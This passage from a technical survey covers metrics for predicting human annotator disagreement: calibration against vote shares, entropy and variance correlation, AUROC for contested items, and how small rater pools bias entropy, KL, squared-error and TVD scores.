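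They then applied temperature scaling to the classifier, dividing its logits by 2. ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but mean TVD from the vote proportions fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The researchers had chosen the temperature on the test items themselves, so 0.03 was close to the lowest ECE that temperature scaling could achieve. The classifier made fewer very bad predictions afterwards, but also fewer nearly perfect ones. On average, it went from more certain than the raters to less certain.

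For comparison, Baan, Aziz and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and used the proportions in that sample as predictions. These predictions had much lower errors than the classifier's, with or without temperature scaling. The comparison somewhat understates the human samples' errors, because the 20 votes were also part of the target.

ECE against the majority can also reverse the ranking of two models. Kohli trained a language model, DeBERTa, on 2,179 ChaosNLI items and tested it on 467 others. One version learned from majority labels and another from the proportions of all 100 votes. Two more used label smoothing, which takes a fixed fraction of the probability from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all answers. Lower is better in every column:

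| Training labels | ECE against majority | Binned error against vote shares | Soft Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.036 | 0.090 | 0.118 |
| Majority, 30% smoothing | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.095 |
| Majority, 50% smoothing | 0.201 | 0.068 | 0.103 |
| Vote proportions | 0.098 | 0.031 | 0.079 |

Training on the vote proportions made calibration almost three times worse when measured against the majority vote, but almost three times better when measured against the proportions themselves. The model with 30% smoothing has nearly the same ECE as the model trained on vote proportions, but it is further from the votes in the other two columns.

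### Calibration to a randomly drawn rater

Tao and colleagues keep ECE but change what counts as correct. For each item, they draw one label at random from the raters' votes and check whether the model's top answer matches it, then compute ECE in 15 confidence bins. They repeat this 100 times and average the results. If raters split 70/30 and the model gives the popular answer 70%, the drawn label matches 70% of the time, so an oracle that predicts the vote proportions no longer looks underconfident.

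One study fitted corrections on half of the SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI and tested them on the other half. Before correction, the language model RoBERTa-Large had an error of 27.8% by the new measure. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 10.6% when fitted to majority labels and to 3.2% when fitted to vote proportions. Fitting to majority labels makes the temperature too low because it rewards confidence even where raters disagree. On a set of small photographs with about 51 votes each, the fitted temperature for one network was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with vote proportions.

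On ChaosNLI, fitting the temperature to one randomly chosen vote per item gave an error of 2.8%, about as low as with all 100 votes. Temperature scaling has a single parameter, so the noise in individual votes averages out over more than a thousand items.

Measuring ECE against a random rater corrects the target, but it still tests only the average calibration of the top answer, so it can reveal little about how well a model predicts the votes on each item. For a second language model, DeBERTa-v3, Tao and colleagues fitted a step function that maps the model's confidence in its top answer to the average vote share for that answer. ECE fell to 2.2%, compared with 11.6% for temperature scaling on majority labels, but the Brier score was slightly worse (0.554 against 0.549). The step function corrects one probability per item and does not use information about how raters divided the remaining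 votes.

Tao and colleagues define these Brier scores as squared distances from the vote proportions, but the published scores are too large for that. Mean agreement among ChaosNLI raters is about 67%, so a model giving each of the three answers one-third would have a squared distance of at most about 0.34. The scores probably compare predictions with individual votes, which adds the raters' disagreement to each score. This addition is the same for every method, so the differences between methods are still informative.

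### Recalibration or training on distributions

If a model's predictions are far from the votes, a developer can recalibrate its outputs or retrain it on vote proportions. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, measured what each option contributes. They used 9,553 Instagram comments that at least three of five raters had considered cyberbullying. The model had to predict how raters would divide among "mild", "moderate" and "severe". All five raters chose the same severity on only 4.1% of comments.

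The researchers trained two versions of one model that differed only in whether they learned from majority labels or vote proportions. They also fitted a correction with 12 parameters, which remixes the model's three log probabilities and can therefore shift probability from one severity level to another. The scores are soft Brier scores, so lower is better:

| Correction | Trained on majority labels | Trained on vote proportions |
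|---|---|---|
| None | 0.294 | 0.155 |
| Temperature, fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | – |
| 12 parameters, fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | – |
| 12 parameters, fitted to vote proportions | 0.144 | 0.137 |

Recalibration alone lowered the majority-trained model's score from 0.294 to 0.144, and training on vote proportions as well lowered it by another 0.007. Bisharat and colleagues conclude that recalibration captures most of the benefit. This is sound practical advice, since fitting 12 numbers takes far less computation than retraining. However, the share of the improvement credited to each step depends on which is applied first, because either one alone removes most of the overconfidence. Training on vote proportions without recalibration already lowers the score to 0.155, and recalibration then lowers it by only another 0.018.

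The small gain from training appears to be real. The researchers hid one vote per comment from both training and recalibration, then scored the models against those votes. The distribution-trained model had the lower Brier score in all ten test folds, by 0.009 on average. However, on the 487 comments that most raters called severe, the majority-trained model was slightly better after recalibration.

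Two further results suggest that a score of 0.144 can be reached with little knowledge of individual comments. Fitting the correction to one vote per comment worked as well as fitting it to all five. A lookup table, which takes only the model's top answer and returns the average vote proportions for comments with that answer, scored 0.154, so most of the improvement over 0.294 is possible without the model's probabilities.

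The same correction helped language model judges that had received the raters' instructions but no training on the task. The score of one judge, Qwen3.6-27B, fell from 0.342 to 0.149, close to the recalibrated classifier's score.

Bisharat and colleagues repeated the comparison on EPIC, an irony dataset, and ConvAbuse, a dataset about abuse of chatbots. Temperature scaling again gave most of the improvement, and training on vote proportions again added a little. The more flexible correction did no better than temperature scaling on EPIC and did worse on ConvAbuse, so its advantage on the Instagram comments may not carry over to other tasks.

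Training mattered more in Li and colleagues' experiments, where a language model playing personas supplied the votes. Temperature scaling reduced the MSE of the judge Gemma-2-9B from 0.116 to 0.084, and reinforcement learning with a reward based on squared error reached 0.076. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the corresponding figures were 0.178, 0.117 and 0.089. For Gemma, choosing by ECE would have favoured temperature scaling over reinforcement learning (0.083 against 0.088), even though its predictions were further from the vote shares.

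### Two populations that one vote per item cannot distinguish

Fitting a temperature requires only averages, so one vote per item is enough. Testing predictions on individual items requires at least two votes per item, as the earlier example of a constant 70% prediction showed. A constant 50% prediction shows more clearly how each metric behaves.

Suppose raters say whether a chatbot's answers are helpful, yes or no. In population A, raters split 50/50 on every item. In population B, all raters say yes to the same half of the items and no to the other half. A model that predicts 50% yes for every item is exactly right for population A but wrong by 50 percentage points on every item for population B.

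With one vote per item, about half the votes are yes in both populations. Both reliability diagrams have a single point at (0.5, 0.5), and the binned calibration error is zero apart from chance variation. Squared error doesn't distinguish the populations either, because each vote is 0 or 1 and so differs from the prediction by 0.5, which makes the MSE 0.25 in both.

A second vote on each item reveals the difference:

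| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say yes | 25% | 50% |
| Both raters say no | 25% | 50% |
| Raters disagree | 50% | 0% |
| MSE against one vote | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| MSE against the share of two votes | 0.125 | 0.25 |

A few items are enough in a case this extreme. In population A, the probability that ten pairs of raters all agree is 1 in 1,024. (The 0.125 in population A comes entirely from the sampling error of two votes.)

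The disagreement rate also shows how much the items in a bin differ. Let c be the mean share of yes votes in the bin and D the proportion of items on which two raters disagree. Two raters disagree about an item with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is its underlying share of yes, so

variance of p within the bin = c(1 − c) − D/2.

This gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for population A and 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 for population B. In a population less extreme than B, where half the items have p = 0.8 and half have p = 0.2, two raters disagree 32% of the time and the variance of p is 0.09. About a hundred items with two votes each would usually distinguish that population from A.

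*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to X-rays, with a second doctor's opinion as the second vote. It also proves that k votes per item give estimates of the first k moments of p across the mixture of items, so two votes give its mean and variance but not its full shape.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of answers to train a model to estimate its own error. The model predicts one person's answer, then predicts another's after seeing the first. In population A, the first vote gives no information about the second, so the second prediction should remain at 50%. In population B, the first vote determines the second, so a well-trained model that cannot tell the items apart should move to 0% or 100%. The size of the change shows how far the original prediction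 may be from p.

A researcher who only wants to test a finished model can plot a second reliability diagram, for disagreement instead of vote share. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (Mimori, Sasada and colleagues, 2021) did this for medical images labelled by several experts. If a model predicts that a share q of raters will answer yes to a yes-or-no question, it implies that two raters will disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which the researcher compares with the observed rate of disagreement. The constant 50% prediction gives the point (0.5, 0.5) in population A and (0.5, 0) in population B. If a model is calibrated on average, its points lie on or below the diagonal, apart from chance, because raters agree more often than the model predicts when it misses differences between items.

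The two votes must come from different people who answer independently. If one rater answers twice, or can see what another rater chose, the votes will agree too often, and population A will look like population B.

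## Whether predicted spread is larger where raters disagree more

A developer who can afford extra ratings for only a tenth of a dataset may want to collect them for the items most likely to divide people. Another may want to leave divisive pairs of answers out of training. Both need a model that ranks items correctly by disagreement, and its exact probabilities matter less. Distances such as TVD and KL do not test this ranking because they score each item separately.

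### Entropy correlation

Entropy correlation is the correlation, across the items of a test set, between the entropy of the prediction and the entropy of the votes. Write g_i for H(q_i), h_i for H(p̂_i), and ḡ and h̄ for their means over all items. Pearson's correlation is then

r = Σ_i (g_i − ḡ)(h_i − h̄) / √(Σ_i (g_i − ḡ)² × Σ_i (h_i − h̄)²).

Pearson's correlation is 1 if the predicted entropies rise in a straight line with the raters' entropies, and 0 if there is no linear relation. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it is 1 whenever the predicted entropies put the items in the same order as the raters' entropies.

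The table shows two invented models on four pairs of answers. For each pair, it gives the share of votes for A and the predicted probability of A.

| | Votes | Overconfident model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Pair 2 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Pair 3 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Pair 4 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Entropy correlation | | 1.00 | −0.93 |
| Mean KL (nats) | | 0.40 | 0.04 |
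| Mean entropy error (bits) | | −0.58 | +0.04 |

The overconfident model gives A at least 90% even when raters are equally divided, and its KL is ten times that of the cautious model. But its entropy falls from pair 1 to pair 4, as the raters' entropy does, so its entropy correlation is 1.00. Correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of a model's entropies or how widely they range. The cautious model is never off by more than 18 percentage points, but its entropies rank the four pairs in the reverse of the raters' order.

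A model that predicted 0.65 for every pair would have an even lower KL, 0.028, but its entropy correlation would be undefined because its entropy would be the same for every pair.

Something similar seems to have happened in a test on real preferences. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, trained a small language model, ModernBERT, to predict how raters would divide over pairs of answers from HelpSteer2. On pairs where a third to a half of the raters disagreed with the majority, its average error was 9.4 percentage points, about half that of the best prompted language model (18.0). But on a random sample of 1,000 pairs, its predicted spread was almost uncorrelated with the raters' spread (0.003). Answering 50% for every pair would give much the same results, since that answer is off by just 10 points on a three-to-two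 vote. So the low error on contested pairs isn't evidence that the model can recognise them.

Recalibration barely changes entropy correlation. With two answers, temperature scaling moves all predictions towards or away from 50% without changing their order, so Spearman's correlation stays the same. With three or more answers, the order can change slightly. In Kohli's experiments on ChaosNLI, temperature scaling raised the entropy correlation of a classifier trained on majority labels from 0.487 to 0.491.

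### Entropy error

To find out whether a model is too certain, Baan, Aziz and colleagues subtract the entropy of the votes from the entropy of the prediction:

entropy error = H(q) − H(p̂).

A negative error means the model's predictions are less spread out than the raters' judgments. The SNLI classifier's average error was −0.26 before temperature scaling and +0.12 after.

They also report the average absolute error, which fell from 0.30 to 0.21 after scaling. Before scaling, the signed and absolute averages were almost equal in size (0.26 and 0.30), so nearly all of the error was overconfidence. Afterwards they were further apart (0.12 and 0.21), because the model had become too uncertain on many items and was still too certain on others.

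The average signed error does not measure ranking. For the cautious model in the table, it is only +0.04 bits because the model is too certain on pair 1 and not certain enough on pair 4, and these errors largely cancel.

### What entropy leaves out

As the necklace example showed, entropy does not depend on which answer has the larger share. A model that swapped the raters' shares for A and B on every pair would still have a perfect entropy correlation, so this metric needs to be reported with one that does depend on which answer raters preferred, such as TVD.

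For ratings, entropy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. It is 1 bit whether half the raters give a 0 and half give a 4, or half give a 1 and half give a 3.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, use variance instead, treating neighbouring ratings as one unit apart:

variance = Σ_k q_k (k − μ)², where μ = Σ_k k q_k.

Variance correlation is the correlation, across items, between the predicted variance and the variance of the ratings. For a yes-or-no question, the variance is q(1 − q), the measure of spread Ni and colleagues used.

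Zhang and Çöltekin also wanted to know whether raters hold opposing views. Standard tests for a distribution with two peaks are unreliable with about five ratings per item, so they proposed a simpler measure, the Opposition Index:

2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid).

P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of low, middle and high ratings. On a scale from 0 to 4, ratings of 0 and 1 are low, 2 is middle, and 3 and 4 are high. The index is 1 if half the ratings are low and half are high, and 0 if there are no low ratings or no high ratings. The table compares the three measures for ten ratings, with variance computed from the shares as in the formula above.

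| Ratings | Entropy (bits) | Variance | Opposition Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five 0s, five 4s | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Five 1s, five 3s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Five 2s, five 3s | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Eight 0s, two 4s | 0.72 | 2.56 | 0.40 |
| Two of each rating | 2.32 | 2.00 | 0.64 |

Entropy is the same in the top three rows, although the disagreement ranges from complete opposition to a difference of one point. It is highest when the ratings are spread evenly over the scale. The Opposition Index distinguishes the mild disagreement between 2s and 3s. But because it pools neighbouring ratings, it gives the same score to a split between 1 and 3 and a split between 0 and 4, while variance is larger for the second.

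Variance and the index also rank the last two rows in opposite orders. Two extreme dissenters among ten raters produce more variance than an even scatter, but a lower index. The right order depends on whether a developer cares more about a few strong objections or two sizeable camps.

Zhang and Çöltekin trained small neural networks to predict ratings of how offensive, hateful or toxic a text was. Spearman's correlation between predicted and observed variance ranged from 0.29 to 0.45 across three datasets. Networks that predicted the whole distribution of ratings ranked texts by variance about as well as networks that predicted the variance directly.

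Their results also show that the correlation depends little on the size of the predicted variance. On the toxicity data, one baseline learned only the share of ratings above the middle of the scale. Its squared error in predicting the variance was more than twice that of the direct method (2.203 against 1.005), probably because a two-way split has variance on a much smaller scale than a five-point rating. But its correlation was nearly as high (0.290 against 0.308).

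The networks were worst at predicting strong opposition. On items with an observed index close to 1, they predicted about 0.4. Zhang and Çöltekin point out that such items are rare and that the text of a comment does not reveal its raters' politics or experience. Some extreme splits among a handful of raters also occur by chance, and even an accurate model would not predict those.

### Picking out contested items

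A developer who wants to filter out divisive items has to sort them into two groups. The usual metric for this is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The researcher labels each test item as contested or not, based on the votes, and the model gives each item a score that should be higher for contested ones. Then

AUROC = P(a random contested item scores higher than a random uncontested one),

with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is what random scores would achieve. If pairs 1 and 2 in the first table count as contested, and entropy is the score, the overconfident model has an AUROC of 1 and the cautious model has 0.

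Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to test reward models. They counted a pair of answers as contested if some raters significantly preferred A and others significantly preferred B, which was true of 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Each type of reward model needed its own score:

| Reward model | Sign that a pair is contested | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
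| One number per answer (Bradley-Terry) | Small gap between the rewards | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and standard deviation per answer | Small gap relative to the standard deviations | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Classifier over five ratings | High probability of 1 times probability of 5 | – | 0.648 |

An AUROC of 0.648 means the classifier ranks a contested pair above an uncontested one about 65% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model did slightly worse than random, although it predicted individual preferences about as accurately as the other two.

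These figures depend on the scoring rule as well as the model. The classifier's rule picks out answers that some people would rate 1 and others 5, which matches the definition of a contested pair better than entropy would. The rule for the model with standard deviations includes a weight that the researchers tuned on 500 other pairs.

Unlike AUROC, accuracy and F1 depend heavily on how common disagreement is. Zhang and Çöltekin report an F1 of about 0.92 for predicting whether raters gave a toxicity item different ratings. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the items, so predicting disagreement every time would also give an F1 of about 0.92 (2 × 0.85 / 1.85).

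Error rates have the same problem. In *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025) tried to detect film reviews with ambiguous sentiment. Their best method without access to vote proportions was wrong 39.8% of the time. Random guessing was wrong 52.3% of the time, but never calling a review ambiguous would have been wrong only 42.8% of the time.

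The results also depend on how "contested" is defined. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, tested eight image classifiers on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 51 votes each. On 50.4% of the photographs, all eight classifiers gave the same answer although the raters were not unanimous. Singh and Pakrashi regard this as a critical failure, but many of these photographs were probably not very ambiguous, because one stray vote out of 51 breaks unanimity and the raters' average entropy was only 7.5% of the maximum.

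### Models trained on one label per item

A classifier trained on single labels is given no information about how raters divided, but its uncertainty still correlates with their disagreement to some extent. Singh and Pakrashi found Spearman correlations between 0.24 and 0.35 on the photographs, and between 0.42 and 0.55 on FER+, a set of faces that up to ten raters had labeled by emotion. They note that the training labels for the faces came from majority votes, while those for the photographs did not. A simpler explanation for the higher correlations on FER+ may be that disagreement varies more among the faces, so there is more variation for a model to predict.

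Prompted language models have done no better. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports entropy correlations between 0.20 and 0.24 for four of them, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. A much smaller model trained for the task reached 0.47. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared standard deviations instead. On HelpSteer2, the spread of an LLM judge's ratings correlated weakly with the spread of human ratings for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and not at all for complexity or verbosity. Noise in the votes lowers all these correlations, especially when items have few raters.

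Several techniques make a classifier less confident without information about how raters divided. Alies and colleagues tested label smoothing and ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. For comparison, they trained networks on vote proportions.

| Method | KL, emotions | Entropy correlation, emotions | KL, film reviews | Entropy correlation, film reviews |
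|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 5.303 | 0.084 | 2.662 | 0.081 |
| Ensemble | 3.271 | 0.218 | 1.788 | 0.212 |
| Label smoothing | 1.115 | 0.155 | 0.245 | 0.135 |
| Vote proportions | 1.489 | 0.375 | 0.208 | 0.290 |

Label smoothing had a far lower KL than the ensemble on both datasets, but also a lower entropy correlation. On the emotion data, it had a lower KL than training on vote proportions, but less than half the entropy correlation. This is likely because smoothing removes the near-zero probabilities that KL penalises most, but does so on every item, whether or not raters disagreed.

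### Label smoothing against real votes

Kohli's ChaosNLI classifiers, described earlier, provide a test of this explanation with 100 votes per item. The results are averages over five training runs. Label smoothing's lowest KL was 0.175, with 20% smoothing. The table also shows KL separately for the thirds of test items with the lowest and highest human entropy.

| Training labels | KL, all items | KL, least contested third | KL, most contested third | Entropy correlation |
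|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.226 | 0.158 | 0.299 | 0.487 |
| Majority, 20% smoothing | 0.175 | – | – | 0.483 |
| Majority, 30% smoothing | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Majority, 50% smoothing | 0.201 | 0.265 | 0.143 | 0.446 |
| Vote proportions | 0.136 | 0.121 | 0.167 | 0.643 |

Kohli tried five levels of smoothing, from 5% to 50%, and the entropy correlation stayed between 0.446 and 0.489. With 30% smoothing and three answers, every training label becomes 80% for the majority answer and 10% for each of the others. The labels for contested and clear items then have the same entropy, so they carry no information about which items divide people.

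At 50% smoothing, the classifier had a lower KL than the vote-trained one on the most contested items (0.143 against 0.167), but its KL was more than twice as high on the least contested items.

Comparing the classifiers on KL alone would somewhat favour the vote-trained one, because it was trained to minimise KL. None of the classifiers was trained for entropy correlation, and the vote-trained one did much better on that measure. The same was true with other starting models. With RoBERTa-large, the correlation was between 0.351 and 0.366 for smoothing and 0.615 for training on votes. With a DeBERTa model that had no earlier training on this kind of task, it was between 0.283 and 0.322 for smoothing and 0.497 for training on votes. Training on votes still did better when Kohli scored the predictions against 20 held-out votes per item.

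The calibration and resolution terms of the squared error help to explain the results:

| Training labels | Calibration (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.033 | 0.160 |
| Majority, 30% smoothing | 0.012 | 0.161 |
| Vote proportions | 0.005 | 0.171 |

Smoothing improved calibration and left resolution almost unchanged, while training on votes improved both. Kohli concludes that resolution measures exactly what entropy correlation does, but the results don't show so close a match. The smoothed classifier has 94% of the vote-trained classifier's resolution but only 72% of its entropy correlation. A model can have high resolution without predicting which items divide people.

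### How many votes each training item needs

Collecting 100 votes per item is expensive, so Kohli repeated the training with random subsets of the votes. Each row of the table below averages 25 runs, from five training seeds and five random subsets, except that the majority-label row has no subsets. The percentages show how much of the improvement from majority labels to 100 votes each number of votes achieved. (These are new runs, so the first and last rows differ slightly from the earlier results.)

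| Votes per training item | KL | Share of KL improvement | Entropy correlation | Share of correlation improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

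Three votes per item gave most of the improvement in KL but only half of that in entropy correlation. Kohli's explanation is that KL depends mainly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few votes estimate fairly well. Entropy also depends on the less popular answers, which take more votes to estimate. The entropy of three votes correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, compared with 0.74 for ten votes and 0.85 for twenty.

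The same pattern appeared on DICES-990, a set of 990 chatbot conversations that raters had judged safe or unsafe. Three votes per conversation gave 90% of the improvement in KL and 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. Kohli calls this result exploratory because the two datasets differ in many ways besides their subject.

Some of the benefit of extra votes is available without collecting them. With ten votes per item, Kohli added a third of an imaginary vote to each of the three answers before calculating the proportions. In runs with a single training seed, this reduced KL from 0.150 to 0.137, almost the same as with 100 real votes (0.136). Entropy correlation rose from 0.594 to 0.617, but the change was not statistically significant and the result was still below the 0.640 from 100 votes.

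For these curves, Kohli varied the number of votes only on the training items. The test items and the validation items that determined when training stopped kept all 100 votes in every row. The finding that about ten votes are enough for KL therefore does not mean that a test set with ten votes per item can measure KL accurately. During training, a classifier can average out errors in the votes over more than 2,000 items. In a test, each prediction is compared with the votes on that one item, so any error in those votes directly affects the score.

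## How small rater pools distort the human distribution

Suppose 70% of a population prefers answer A on every one of a thousand pairs, and four raters judge each pair. By chance, the raters will be unanimous on about 25% of the pairs, split three to one on 49% and evenly on 26%. A researcher who sees only the votes would conclude that some pairs are clear and others contested, although the population is divided the same way on all of them. A model that predicts 0.7 for every pair is correct, but any score that treats the raters' vote shares as the true distribution will give it an error.

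With some metrics, this error is harmless because it is the same on average for every model. With others, a model can improve its expected score by moving its prediction away from the true human distribution.

### Vote shares are right on average

If raters vote independently, the share of votes for answer k has mean p_k and variance

p_k (1 − p_k) / n.

If 70% of people prefer an answer, the standard error of the measured share is 0.26 with three raters and 0.20 with five. Small pools can also get the majority wrong. If 60% of the population prefers A to B, a majority of three raters will prefer B 35% of the time.

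Baan, Aziz and colleagues note that vote shares are an unbiased estimate of p. Their errors therefore cancel over many items, but only in calculations that are linear in p̂, such as an average. Entropy, squares and absolute values are not linear, so an unbiased p̂ can still produce a biased score.

### Entropy is too low

Take a population that is evenly divided between A and B, so that its entropy is 1 bit. Four raters will all agree one time in eight, which gives an entropy of 0. They will split three to one half the time (0.811 bits) and evenly three times in eight (1 bit). The mean is

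0.5 × 0.811 + 0.375 × 1 = 0.78 bits.

The errors can't cancel here, because no vote can have more than 1 bit of entropy and most have less. The average entropy of the votes also falls short for any population that is not unanimous, because entropy is concave, meaning that the average entropy of several distributions is never higher than the entropy of their average. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) gives a full proof and derives the size of the shortfall.

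The derivation starts from the cross-entropy between the votes and the true distribution, −Σ_k p̂_k log p_k. This is linear in p̂, so its mean is simply H(p). Since KL(p̂‖p) equals this cross-entropy minus H(p̂), taking means gives

E[H(p̂)] = H(p) − E[KL(p̂‖p)].

KL is never negative, so the observed entropy is too low on average by exactly the mean KL between the votes and the truth. When p̂ is close to p, that KL is approximately

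Σ_k (p̂_k − p_k)² / (2p_k).

The mean of (p̂_k − p_k)² is the variance p_k (1 − p_k)/n. Substituting it cancels p_k and leaves Σ_k (1 − p_k)/(2n). The probabilities sum to one, so the shortfall is about

(K − 1) / (2n) nats.

For two answers and four raters, this approximation gives 0.125 nats, or 0.18 bits. The exact figure is 0.22 bits, because the approximation assumes that the vote shares are close to p, and with four votes they are often far from it. Paninski (2003) proves in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* that, for pools of any size, the shortfall never exceeds ln(1 + (K − 1)/n) nats and shrinks with each additional vote.

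The table gives exact values for the evenly divided population. Its last three columns are noise floors, the average scores of a model that correctly predicts 0.5.

| Votes per item | Mean entropy (bits) | (K − 1)/(2n), nats | KL floor (nats) | MSE floor | TVD floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.347 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.167 | 0.216 | 0.083 | 0.250 |
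| 4 | 0.78 | 0.125 | 0.152 | 0.063 | 0.188 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.100 | 0.116 | 0.050 | 0.188 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.025 | 0.123 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.040 |

The approximation is good from about ten votes here, but it overstates the shortfall when nearly everyone agrees. If 95% of the population prefers A, the true entropy is 0.286 bits, while the entropy of a sample of four votes averages 0.153 bits. The shortfall is 0.133 bits, or 0.092 nats, compared with the 0.125 nats that the formula gives. In a unanimous population, the actual shortfall is zero.

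The distortion is greater for rating scales because K, the number of categories, is larger. If a population spreads its ratings evenly over a five-point scale, the true entropy is 2.32 bits, but the entropy of five raters' ratings averages only 1.61 bits.

This bias carries over to the entropy error, H(q) − H(p̂). With four votes per pair, on pairs that divide people evenly, a perfect model appears too uncertain by 0.22 bits, and a model that is overconfident by that amount appears correct. The bias has little effect on the entropy errors that Baan, Aziz and colleagues reported for their classifier, because each item had 100 votes. With three possible answers, that many votes reduces the shortfall to about 0.014 bits.

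The bias has affected published findings in other fields. Arora and colleagues repeated a study of how strongly the gender of nouns for inanimate things is associated with the adjectives that modify them. The study measured this association as a difference between two entropies. For Spanish, the difference fell from 20.5% to 10.5% of its maximum when Arora and colleagues replaced the plug-in estimates with better ones, but it remained statistically significant.

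### Noise floors for KL and squared error

The formula for the entropy shortfall also gives the noise floor for KL. A perfect predictor reports q = p, so its expected KL is E[KL(p̂‖p)], which equals the expected entropy shortfall. With four raters and a true 50/50 split, that is 0.152 nats. An overconfident model scored almost the same (0.154) on the necklace pair, where it predicted 0.9 and the vote share was 0.7.

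For any other prediction, the same reasoning gives

E[KL(p̂‖q)] = KL(p‖q) + H(p) − E[H(p̂)].

The first term is the model's real error, and the rest is the noise floor. Squared error has the same structure:

E[(q − p̂)²] = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n.

Mimori and colleagues call the plug-in version of squared error "severely biased" and demonstrate the bias on artificial data. For each item, they drew a true share at random between 0 and 1, generated two or five labels from it, and scored a predictor that knew the true share, so its real error was zero. The formula above implies an average squared error of 0.083 with two labels per item and 0.033 with five. A model that always predicts 0.5 has a real squared error of 0.083 on the same items, so a perfect model tested with two labels per item would score no better than this model tested with very many labels per item.

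A researcher therefore can't compare scores from datasets with different pool sizes, even if the formula, the number of answers and the difficulty of the items are the same. Ratios between scores are also unreliable. Suppose two models have true KLs of 0.05 and 0.10 nats on evenly divided pairs, so the second model's KL is twice the first's. With four votes per pair, their expected scores are 0.20 and 0.25, and the second model looks only 25% worse.

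Noise from small rater pools affects some parts of the squared error much more than others. Suppose 500 items fall into ten bins, and each item has four votes from a population that is evenly divided on it. The noise adds 0.0625 to the MSE, and nearly all of it goes into the fixed term, the variance of the vote shares. The calibration term rises by only about 0.001, because each bin averages the votes on about 50 items, and the resolution term rises by a similar amount. Small pools therefore barely distort measurements of average calibration if the bins are large. Mimori and colleagues point out that the bias grows in small bins whose items have widely varying votes.

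### Which metrics can pick the wrong winner

Small pools raise the expected KL of every model by the same amount, and the same is true of squared error. To see why, subtract one model's score from another's. For KL, the entropy of the votes drops out and leaves

KL(p̂‖q) − KL(p̂‖q′) = Σ_k p̂_k log(q′_k / q_k),

which is linear in p̂. The p̂² terms drop out of the difference between two squared errors in the same way. The vote shares are right on average, so both differences are too. On a small test set, chance can still reverse a close comparison, but neither metric systematically favours a wrong prediction.

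*Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl, 2013) gives the general theory. The paper compares a climate model's distribution of, for example, yearly maximum temperatures with a limited number of observations. A distance is "k-proper" if no prediction has a smaller expected distance from k observations (n here) than the true distribution does. Any distance derived from a proper scoring rule is k-proper for every k. Such a rule scores a forecast against a single outcome and gives the true probabilities the best expected score. The derived distance is the prediction's average score over the observations minus the average score that the observed proportions would get.

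Log loss produces KL in this way, and the Brier score produces squared error. The argument applies to KL(p̂‖q), which puts the votes first, although the formula printed in the paper puts the prediction first. If the raters' votes aren't independent, the noise floor changes, but the expected ranking stays correct as long as each vote follows p.

TVD and JSD do not have this property. The next table shows expected scores when three raters judge a pair on which 85% of the population prefers A. The best score in each column is in bold.

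| Predicted share for A | KL (nats) | MSE | JSD (nats) | TVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (the truth) | **0.179** | **0.043** | 0.051 | 0.184 |
| 0.95 | 0.249 | 0.053 | **0.049** | 0.161 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.065 | 0.064 | **0.150** |

Predicting that nobody prefers B gives the lowest average total variation distance (TVD). All three raters choose A 61% of the time, and the prediction then has a TVD of zero. It is off by at least 33 points in the other 39% of cases, but these are too rare to outweigh the advantage.

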